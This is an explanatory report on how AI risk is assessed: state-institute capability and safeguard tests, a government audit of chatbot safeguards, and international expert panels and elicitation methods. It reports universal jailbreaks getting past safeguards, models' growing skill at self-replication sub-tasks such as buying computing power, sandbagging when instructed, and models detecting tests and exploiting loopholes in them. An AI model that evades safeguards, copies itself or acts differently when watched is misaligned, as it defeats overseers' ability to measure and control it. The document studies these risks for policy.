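Tests by state institutes give an assessment a direct measurement of what a model can do. IST, an organisation that surveyed experts on AI and cyber security, argued that a government without its own benchmarks has to take claims about capability "on faith", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The institutes publish at least part of their methods, but so few details of the American test of Anthropic's Mythos model on classified systems were public that outsiders could conclude little from it.

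### How an institute tests a model

Developers give the UK AI Security Institute access to their models for testing, sometimes before public release. The Institute's staff can send requests to a model but often can't fine-tune it, although someone who stole its weights could. The Institute depends on companies' cooperation for early access, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 doesn't name the models or companies behind its results.

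The tester must also choose whether to run the model with its safeguards, which include training to refuse harmful requests and programs that block harmful answers. Testing with safeguards shows roughly what an ordinary user could get from the model, while testing without them shows what someone could get after stealing the model or getting round the safeguards. If a model with safeguards scores zero on dangerous questions, an assessor can't tell whether it lacked the knowledge or the safeguards blocked its answers.

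The Institute tests safeguards separately, by having its staff pose as attackers. They look for "universal jailbreaks", attacks that get forbidden answers to many different harmful requests, and they have found one for every system they have tested. In one test of safeguards against biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to find one, using a publicly known weakness. Another leading system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much weaker. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack, and capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted. The improvement seems to come mostly from the effort companies put into defences.

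Most tasks need an outcome that somebody can check. In many cyber tests, the staff hide a short piece of text, called a flag, that the model can get only by exploiting a weakness, so finding it proves the attack worked. A model's laboratory instructions are harder to mark. The Institute has other language models score them from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. Its researchers then checked some of them in a real laboratory.

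A model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Three successes in the Institute's usual ten runs give that task a score of 0.3. The Institute averages the scores over all the tasks and calculates a standard error:

SE = *s* / √*n*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the task scores and *n* is the number of tasks. If *s* is 0.4 and there are 16 tasks, the standard error is 10 percentage points. Halving it would take 64 tasks. Running the same 16 tasks more often would help much less, because it would reveal little about how the model does on other tasks.

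Interpreting a model's score also requires a human score to compare it with. The Institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry and gave them to people with PhDs or equivalent professional experience. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The Institute reports that the best models now beat the experts by up to 60%. This is a relative figure, so in biology it means a score of about 61% (1.6 × 38%), not 98%. Specialists know some areas much better than others, so a model that beats the average expert on a broad set of questions may still do worse on a particular question than an expert who specializes in that area.

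### The results up to late 2025

The Institute found large improvements in every field it tested:

| Test | Earlier result | Best result by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 40% below the experts' score in 2022 | 60% above it |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person over an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | 42% |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% |

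Models first wrote workable instructions for complex experiments in late 2024. By 2025, every frontier model the Institute tested was better than the experts at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. The models still struggled to complete the whole design of a plasmid, a small circle of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. They could find the right pieces of DNA in online databases but sometimes put them together in the wrong order.

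The Institute also tested whether AI helps people without scientific training to write instructions for a procedure with viruses. The odds of producing a workable version were 4.7 times as high for people with AI as for a group with only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The difference in success rates is smaller than this ratio of odds suggests. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would have been 20 to 80, or 0.25. The AI group's odds would then have been about 1.18, which is a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times that of the internet group. This would still be a large effect, but on writing a plan rather than carrying it out.

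In 2025, a model could for the first time complete some expert-level cyber security tasks, which usually require more than ten years' experience. Models were less capable of longer attacks, which the Institute tested by hiding nine flags in a network of computers built to imitate a target. Of the first three flags, models were increasingly able to find the easiest but seldom found the other two.

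These scores partly reflect the testers' skill, because a model's performance depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. After two weeks of improving one scaffold, the staff raised a leading model's success on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% as much text processing. An attacker with more time or better ideas might get even better performance from the same model.

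### Can a model copy itself?

The rise in self-replication scores is probably the Institute's most alarming result, because a model that could copy itself onto computers its developer doesn't control would be much harder to shut down. It is also easy to misread, since the scores are for smaller tasks involved in self-replication, such as buying computing power from a cloud company or passing the identity checks needed to open a financial account. The best model of early 2023 succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts across 11 such tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded in more than 60%.

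The 60% is an average over separate tasks, not the chance that a model would escape. To replicate in the real world, a model would have to complete several stages in order without anyone noticing. The best models did well at getting money and computing power, but were much worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at each of the first three stages but only 10% of the time at the fourth has an average of 70%, but its chance of completing all four is about 7% (0.9³ × 0.1), assuming the stages are independent.

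The Institute warns that the tasks are simplified and that success on them doesn't guarantee a model could do the same in a real setting. At the time, it considered models unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions. The tests also measure ability rather than inclination, since staff tell the model what to do, and the Institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The trend in the results still matters because a government would want to know that models are getting better at replicating before one can do it in the real world.

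### The cyber tests of 2026

Models improved at long cyberattacks within months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and tests in May produced 6 successes out of 10.

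The increase from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of a real difference. If nine successes fell at random among two batches of ten attempts, the batches would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. It matters more that a model completed the whole attack at all, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. At a 30% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%. Real attackers may get fewer chances, because a failed attempt can alert the target.

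Small improvements in reliability at each step can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a long attack, which helps explain why models can go from almost never finishing one to finishing it regularly. If the steps were equally hard and independent, and one failure ended the attack, a model that got each step right 90% of the time would finish all 32 only about 3% of the time (0.9³²). At 96.3% per step it would finish 30% of the time, and at 98.4% it would finish 60% of the time. Real models can recover from some mistakes, so these figures are only a rough guide.

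The Institute also revised its estimate of how quickly the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete is doubling, from every eight months in November 2025 to every 4.7 months by February 2026. The length grows 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster rate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the new estimate measures the trend since the reasoning models of late 2024, and that models had to succeed 80% of the time with a limit on how much text they could process. The old estimate applied at both 50% and 80% reliability, so a stricter success rate doesn't explain the change.

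Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calls its set of cyber tasks "narrow" and says it is unclear whether the two models mark the start of a faster trend. This caution is right, since two results could be a one-off jump. But a planner who had relied on the eight-month estimate would already have had a badly outdated forecast after half a year.

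### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap is the difference between what a test score shows and what a model does or causes in real use. Tests can overstate a model's danger because they often leave out costs, delays and the difficulty of fitting the model into real work. They can also understate it if the testers use a poor scaffold or can't fine-tune the model.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Institute confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found none in which a model wrote that it intended to underperform. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The monitor could only read what models wrote, so the search doesn't rule out sandbagging that they didn't write about.

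The best way to measure the gap is to give people a model and see whether they do better with it. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices. Of those who had AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of lab work, compared with 6.6% of those without it. This seems to contradict the Institute's biology results, since models that outscored experts on written questions gave novices no measurable help in finishing the work.

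The trial can't show that AI made no difference, though. The percentages come from 4 of 77 people finishing with AI and 5 of 76 without. If one more person had finished in the AI group and one fewer in the other, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 2.8 by a standard approximation, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or nearly tripling it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

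They also used models from mid-2025, about when the Institute first saw models outperform experts at solving laboratory problems from photographs. A novice at the bench might need that kind of help most. Models have improved considerably since, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on written tests didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers in 2025. It is weak evidence about novices using today's models, and weaker still about people who already have laboratory training.

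The Institute has reported more success with AI assistance. In its internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But the most determined participants may have both used the model more and worked harder, so this doesn't show that the extra use caused their success. The Institute's experiment with written instructions is stronger evidence because it had a comparison group, but a novice with a workable plan would still have to do the practical work that most people in the trial failed at.

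### An American test of chatbots' safeguards

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as a member of the public might. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (November 2026) reports that the safeguards of all four reacted to the investigators' requests, but that the investigators got round them and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. The GAO said that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots had put it together in hours instead of weeks or months.

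Senator Maggie Hassan, who had asked for the audit, said the AI threat to public safety was "no longer theoretical", according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The audit shows that the safeguards on four popular products could fail in the spring of 2026, which fits the British finding that every system had a universal jailbreak. But the GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use them to compare the products, so the audit can't show how often safeguards fail or which company has the best ones.

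The GAO's test also didn't measure uplift, meaning how much better a person does with AI than without it. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reported that the GAO accepted a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of its work. OpenAI complained that readers couldn't always tell what ChatGPT had contributed and what had come from the investigators. This matters because experienced investigators may fill gaps that would stop a novice, and a novice might not have caught the errors in some of the chatbots' answers.

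The products had also changed by the time the audit came out. OpenAI gave its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, and said the model generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. GAO did not independently verify this.

### From capability to risk

A model that can carry out an attack is dangerous only if somebody uses it for one, or if it acts that way without instructions. For deliberate misuse, a simple formula separates what tests measure from what they don't:

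expected successful attacks = *N* × *a* × *s* × (1 − *d*).

Here *N* is the number of people who intend to attack in a given year, *a* is the share who can get a suitable model, *s* is their chance of success against an undefended target, and *d* is the chance that defences stop an otherwise successful attack. Capability tests mainly help estimate *s*. Suppose 100 people intend to attack, half can get the model, and defences stop 90% of otherwise successful attacks. If a better model raises *s* from 2% to 10%, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.5 a year. But if nobody knows whether 10 or 1,000 people intend to attack, the expected number with the better model could be anywhere from 0.05 to 5 a year, and more testing of the model wouldn't narrow that range.

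Tests of safeguards provide some evidence about access, but intelligence agencies are better placed to judge intent, and evidence about defences has to come from the organisations under attack. These factors also affect each other. More people may attempt attacks if a tool makes them easier, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses.

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a February 2026 attack in which someone with little skill used stolen passwords and several commercial AI services to break into devices. The devices had weak passwords and didn't require a second form of identification. AI apparently helped the attacker work at scale, but ordinary security measures might well have stopped the break-ins. Testing the AI model alone would not have shown how much these defences matter.

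Even *s* is hard to measure, according to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026). No government asked for this study. The National Academies, private non-profit institutions with a congressional charter, convened it themselves in response to growing interest in the subject, and a family fund paid for it, as Galvin (2026) confirms in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*. The study makes no formal recommendations, and its authors, Bliss, England and Vigna, take responsibility for the content.

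Bliss and colleagues found no widely accepted framework for measuring how well AI performs cyber attacks or defence, or for tracking how these abilities change. The UK Institute has its own methods, but another institute using different tasks, scaffolds or computing limits could reach a different figure for the same model. Bliss and colleagues add that generative AI has no clear guarantees about its behaviour, so even experts can't always predict what a system will do, particularly when an adversary tries to manipulate it. In their view, this uncertainty makes it harder for policymakers to match their response to the danger.

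They still judged that AI would probably favour attackers in the near term, based more on how attackers and defenders work than on test scores. An attacker can use AI to find a weakness faster and needs only one, while defenders have to protect everything. Before defenders install a fix, they often need to coordinate several teams and check that it won't break something else. Better models alone don't remove those delays, so a government that wants to know whether the danger is growing also needs to measure how quickly its own organisations repair their systems.

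## How does an international expert panel agree on what the evidence shows?

Studies of AI risk often suggest different conclusions, as the British biology tests and the laboratory trial with novices did. The best-known attempt to weigh such results together is the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contributed to its 2026 edition. They differed on some points, so the findings depend partly on who settled the wording.

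### From a summit to a series

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments called for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The UK government, as host, then commissioned it from Bengio and planned one version for the second quarter of 2024 and a fuller one for the fourth. The interim report came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, about a month late.

The team soon found a year too long to wait between editions, so it published two short updates in late 2025. It wrote about the October update that the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report", as quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. The second full report followed on 3 February 2026, shortly before an AI summit in India.

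The report still has no permanent host. The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to keep providing a secretariat until they find a suitable international host. For the 2026 edition, staff of the UK AI Security Institute shared the secretariat's work with Mila, a Quebec research institute that Bengio advises.

### Who has the final say

The chair, Yoshua Bengio, has the most power. Under the UK government's rules, he decides the scope, chooses the writers and has the final say on the content, including the wording. He also appoints senior advisers, who guide the writers.

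Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to Bletchley nominates one person, as do the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The UK government's list of members includes officials, such as Mona Nemer, Canada's chief science adviser, and academics. The panel meets at least twice for each report and gives only technical feedback, so its members do not endorse any policy. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list China among the nominating countries but not the United States, where companies build many of the leading models.

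Outside specialists read early drafts before the panel and the other reviewers see a combined version. Eighteen companies and about thirty civil society organisations reviewed the 2026 edition.

If panel members disagree about a draft, the chair and the secretariat look for wording that everyone can accept. If they can't find any, the chair decides. Members who still object to the near-final version can't keep a sentence out of the report, but they can ask for a footnote or an appendix entry noting their disagreement. The government wrote these rules for the first report, and Bengio and colleagues describe a very similar process for the second.

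Even when the panel agrees on a report, readers can't assume that any particular expert believes any particular sentence. According to the disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual writer or adviser, any supporting government or even the chair. Readers can take the report as a careful summary that many experts had the chance to correct.

### What the 2026 edition claims

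Bengio and colleagues describe their evidence as uneven. They consider it robust for some harms, including those from AI-generated media and cyber security vulnerabilities, but they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks that depend on future AI abilities.

Bengio and colleagues report good evidence that models contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but mixed evidence that this knowledge helps anyone build one. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at finding faults in virology procedures. Most studies of whether people do better with AI had found small effects or none, but a newer one, published by Anthropic, found that models without safeguards helped substantially with tasks that stand in for steps in acquiring a bioweapon. The earlier studies were small and used models that are now out of date, so Bengio and colleagues don't treat them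 as reassuring, and they call for larger studies to confirm the newer result. The randomised trial with 153 novices came out in February 2026, too late for them to consider.

Researchers use stand-in tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, because studying the real ones could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. Someone then has to judge how far success with low-risk bacteria predicts success with a dangerous pathogen, because there is no legal way to test it.

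The review also covers specialised AI tools trained on biological data. One study found that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Bengio and colleagues say it is still unclear how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials, hold attackers back, and whether AI mainly helps novices or experts.

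In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make such weapons. Both companies said they lacked definitive evidence, so the safeguards do not prove that the models were dangerous.

The evidence on cyber attacks is stronger, because criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in real operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Another agent finished in the top 5% of teams in a major contest, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. The National Academies study concludes that attackers would probably gain more in the near term, but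 its three authors could agree on such a judgement more easily than a hundred people could.

Bengio and colleagues judge that current AI systems lack the capabilities needed to cause a loss of control, but are getting better at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. They report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so nobody can be sure that testing before release would reveal a dangerous ability. This also weakens their judgement about current systems, which presumably rests partly on the same kind of test.

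The panel expects AI to automate a wide range of cognitive tasks. Early studies show no effect on overall employment, but there are some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. The size of the future effect is unknown because economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the ones that disappear.

### Four futures for 2030

For the period to 2030, Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios developed by the OECD:

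| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but make mistakes and need a lot of help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants on longer tasks, but can't reliably learn new skills | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
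| Progress continues | Complete many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own | DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020 |

If the length of tasks that models can complete kept growing as it has recently, it would lead roughly to the third scenario. The OECD considers all four plausible, and Bengio and colleagues do not say which is most likely. Leaving that open is honest, but a government can't prepare equally well for a plateau and for machines that match people at most mental work.

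They do report some probabilities from a pilot study in which participants estimated how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with a record of skilled forecasting.

In one place, the numbers in the chapter don't seem to fit together. According to the studies that Bengio and colleagues cite, better algorithms make AI training about three times as efficient each year, though the true rate could be anywhere from two to six. They go on to say that at the upper bound of current estimates, developers could match a model's abilities with 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. Over the four years from 2026, the three rates give

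2⁴ = 16, 3⁴ = 81 and 6⁴ ≈ 1,300.

A saving of 10 to 100 times therefore matches the low and middle rates, while the upper rate would give a saving more than ten times as large. The difference matters for any law that relies on compute thresholds, such as the one the Gladstone plan proposed. If the upper rate is right, a threshold set in 2026 would start to miss equally capable models much sooner than the text suggests. The review by more than 100 experts did not catch this error.

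### How the climate panel does it

When the UK government announced the report's principles, it said good practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had inspired them. But the IPCC's process differs from the report's. Scientists write the full IPCC reports, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists attend and can object to changes that contradict the full report.

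Suppose government delegates had to approve the finding that current AI systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. A government whose companies build those systems might want the report to say only that, while another might insist on adding that the relevant abilities are improving. The delegates would have to negotiate until nobody objected. The final sentence might well be vaguer than the one the scientists wrote, but a government that had approved it could hardly dismiss it later.

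Bengio's team could publish the AI report two months after its cut-off for evidence, whereas the IPCC takes years over each full assessment. That delay is tolerable for a field with long records of temperature, but it would make a report on frontier AI almost useless. Governments also could not weaken findings they disliked in the AI report. However, no government has committed itself to those findings, so a minister who finds one inconvenient can point out that the panel only gave advice.

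*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal for the United Nations, offers a compromise in which an advisory council would aim for consensus but could amend or approve the text with a two-thirds majority. In a council of 30, any 20 members could pass an amendment, so a single objector couldn't block one. This would make delay less likely, but it would also let two-thirds of the council rewrite a finding that the authors thought was correct. For a technology that changes this quickly, Bengio's arrangement seems better, provided that readers can see how the chair uses his power.

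### Objections to the report

Readers can currently see little of how the panel reaches agreement. The rules require contributors' names to be public, but they do not require the chair to publish reviewers' comments or his reasons for rejecting any, both of which the IPCC publishes. Bengio, the chair, also has strong views. Speaking as a researcher and not as chair, he told Transformer that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest. Several of the writers work for organisations concerned with AI risk, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI.

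The range of contributors makes a one-sided report less likely. Senior advisers to the 2026 edition included both Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Narayanan's frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. But a chair can consult critics and still ignore them, so publishing the rejected comments would be a better defence against the charge of bias.

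Another objection is that much of the evidence hasn't been peer reviewed. The UK government accepted this from the start because the field moves fast. Peer review often takes longer than a model stays at the frontier, so requiring it would exclude most evidence about the latest systems.

The reliance on company data is harder to defend. When Bengio and colleagues compare models with experts on tasks related to biological and chemical weapons, all their sources come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies designed or chose the tests, decided what to publish, and have a commercial interest in appearing both capable and careful. The team marks company documents with an asterisk in its citations, which at least helps readers decide how much to trust them. More testing by state institutes would be a better remedy, although those also depend on companies for access.

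The report also lacks a common scale of confidence. Bengio and colleagues write that AI will "likely" automate many cognitive tasks, but they give no range of probability for the word, so readers have to guess. British intelligence analysts use "likely" to mean a probability of 55–75%, while in IPCC reports it means at least 66%.

Bengio and colleagues could use such scales and still describe the gaps in the evidence for each risk, as they do now. Readers learn more from a specific gap than from a label such as "low confidence", and scales could give a false impression of precision, since the evidence runs from documented fraud to theoretical argument. But a confidence rating of the kind intelligence analysts use would let a busy minister see at a glance that the case on cyber attacks is stronger than the case on loss of control.

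### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a second international body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Its 40 members sit in a personal capacity and come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States and China. They serve for three years, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel.

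The members took up their posts in February 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Ressa said at the launch that they had written the report in about a month and a half, according to an automatic UN transcript.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has a wider mandate than Bengio's other report. It assesses opportunities as well as risks, and covers subjects such as farming, human rights, child safety and culture. It also writes for every UN member state, most of which lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves. In principle, neither body recommends policy. When a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended international checks on models before release, Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise its work. The panel's members did not keep strictly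 to this rule, since they wrote that "proactive investment is needed" to make AI work in more of the world's languages.

The panel's main warning is that AI capabilities are improving faster than the methods for managing the risks, which could lead to catastrophe. The panel reports that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that cases of agents breaking them are increasing. It also estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%.

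Some of the panel's conclusions go further than the evidence it cites. One American study found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, whereas Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel treats this difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the studies might also have covered different workers or measured exposure differently.

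Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and as the minimum that all the members accept. But according to the printed disclaimer, there was only a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa argued that when 40 people must agree, they tend to move towards the centre and away from the most alarming claims. The report isn't clearly a floor, though, because members who thought the dangers were exaggerated may also have had to compromise. If they did, it could overstate some risks and understate others.

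The panel's independence is also in dispute. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These links are a good reason for the UN to disclose the members' interests in detail, though they don't show that anyone changed a finding.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans short briefs on urgent subjects. According to its *Preliminary Report* page, it will also publish another annual report in time for a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The United Nations (2026) describes the 2027 report as the panel's first comprehensive one.

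The two bodies overlap. Besides Bengio, the computer scientists Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Both bodies also draw on much of the same published research. Their agreement that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, for example, is therefore weaker confirmation than if two unconnected groups had reached the same conclusion from different evidence.

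## How is expert opinion collected and combined, and who chooses the experts?

Members of an international panel look for wording they can all accept. Other assessors ask each expert for a judgement, often a number, and then combine the answers. The figure they publish depends on which experts they invited, how they asked and how they combined the answers.

### Interviews and surveys

The Gladstone report relied on open interviews. These are a good way to find out what happens inside AI companies, but they don't work well for estimating a probability, because answers to different questions can't be combined.

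In a survey everybody gets the same questions, so the organisers can count the answers, as in the Australian study of five AI threats. But the wording can greatly change the answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament on threats to humanity and also surveyed the public. The public's estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when FRI asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. A reader pointed this out in the comments on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. An FRI employee replied that the effect was probably smaller among specialists, who already had considered views, and among people used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

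### Delphi rounds

Surveys show what people believe at one moment, including any misunderstandings. The Delphi method gives experts a chance to correct them. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its core features as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Experts answer, see the group's answers and reasons without names attached, then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague.

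*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they said they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In the later rounds, the experts saw the comments and charts of everyone's answers, and could revise their own answers.

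For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe if governments and companies took no further measures was at least 10%. The average was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyber attacks (21.0%). Both figures fell to 12% when the experts assumed "pragmatic" measures, though they may not all have had the same measures in mind.

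Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the overall chance of catastrophe and warn readers against inferring it from the figures for the 18 risks. The overall chance depends on how the risks are related. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the risks overlap and could have common causes. If the others occurred only when the most likely one did, the overall chance would be 21.5%, the highest single figure.

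The Delphi study's definition of catastrophe also has a much lower threshold than some others. FRI's tournament required roughly 800 million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in such tournaments put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%. A cyber attack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in FRI's tournament.

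For AI, a Delphi study is most useful for showing which disagreements remain after experts read each other's reasons. Here the experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without past cases, such as misaligned AI. The method can't show who is right, and it may also spread a shared error. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts can give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure. In a Delphi study, an expert who mentions such a failure in a comment will remind the others of it.

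### Testing the experts first

Roger Cooke's "classical model" accounts for how well experts judge their own uncertainty. The analyst adds calibration questions from the experts' field whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. For every question, each expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

Over ten calibration questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect the true answer to fall outside their range once. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, calculate that the probability of such an expert missing three or more times is 0.07, and five or more times 0.002. The accuracy score is a probability of this kind, so a low score means bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the misses. Experts also score higher for narrower ranges, because a range wide enough to cover everything is accurate but useless. The analyst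 multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Many experts score poorly when their accuracy is tested. In 33 studies on various subjects, only 87 of 320 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In one study, nine specialists estimated the damage that invasive species had done to the Great Lakes. Two of them received all the weight, and their combined answers had an accuracy score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 when all nine were weighted equally.

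Colson and Cooke report that when experts rank each other, the rankings match years of experience and publication records rather than performance on the questions. A government that picks advisers by reputation may therefore miss the experts who would perform best.

Cooke invented the method, so his evidence for it deserves some scrutiny. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes an early comparison for judging the method by its own scoring formula and on the same questions that had set the weights. Colson and Cooke partly answer this objection by testing the method on calibration questions that were not used to set the weights. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Another weakness is that the method assumes calibration questions are independent, which analysts rarely check, according to *Calibration scoring under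 dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026). Ten questions about AI benchmarks might amount to far fewer independent tests, because one surprisingly good model could make an expert wrong about all of them.

Cooke's method could work well for some questions about AI. A state institute could ask experts to predict its unpublished test results, then weight their forecasts of next year's results by their scores. It is much less clear which calibration questions would suit forecasts of a catastrophe. Colson and Cooke say that expert judgement is unsuitable where a field lacks relevant expertise and measurements, and that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. Loss of control would depend on the behaviour of developers, governments and the AI systems.

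Experts also make plain mistakes that a good procedure should catch. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how much AI would raise various risk factors for cyber crime above a stated baseline. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it. Another gave the same estimates whether the AI could do easy tasks or hard ones. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. That is unfortunate, because capability tests don't measure the number of attackers either.

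### Five experts and three answers

Even perfectly careful answers have to become a single number before a risk can go on a grid like Britain's. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI disaster over the next five years at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. Here are three common ways to combine them:

| Method | Result | British likelihood band |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 2% | 1–5% |
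| Geometric mean of the odds | About 2.9% | 1–5% |
| Arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) | 12.6% | 5–25% |

To calculate the geometric mean, one first converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The five odds are about 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is about 0.030, which is a probability of about 2.9%.

The most worried expert accounts for 10 of the 12.6 percentage points in the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low answers. If the least worried expert said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would still be 12.6%, but the geometric mean would drop to about 0.7%, which is in a lower band. Changing the highest or lowest answer doesn't affect the median, as long as the middle expert stays in the middle.

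The arithmetic mean suits a planner who thinks one of the five experts is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean makes more sense if the experts have similar evidence and their errors are as likely to multiply the odds as to divide them. The median protects well against careless answers, but it also ignores an outlier who knows something the others don't. Under Cooke's method, the result depends on which experts pass the test. If only those who said 1% and 10% passed, and they had equal weight, the result would be 5.5%.

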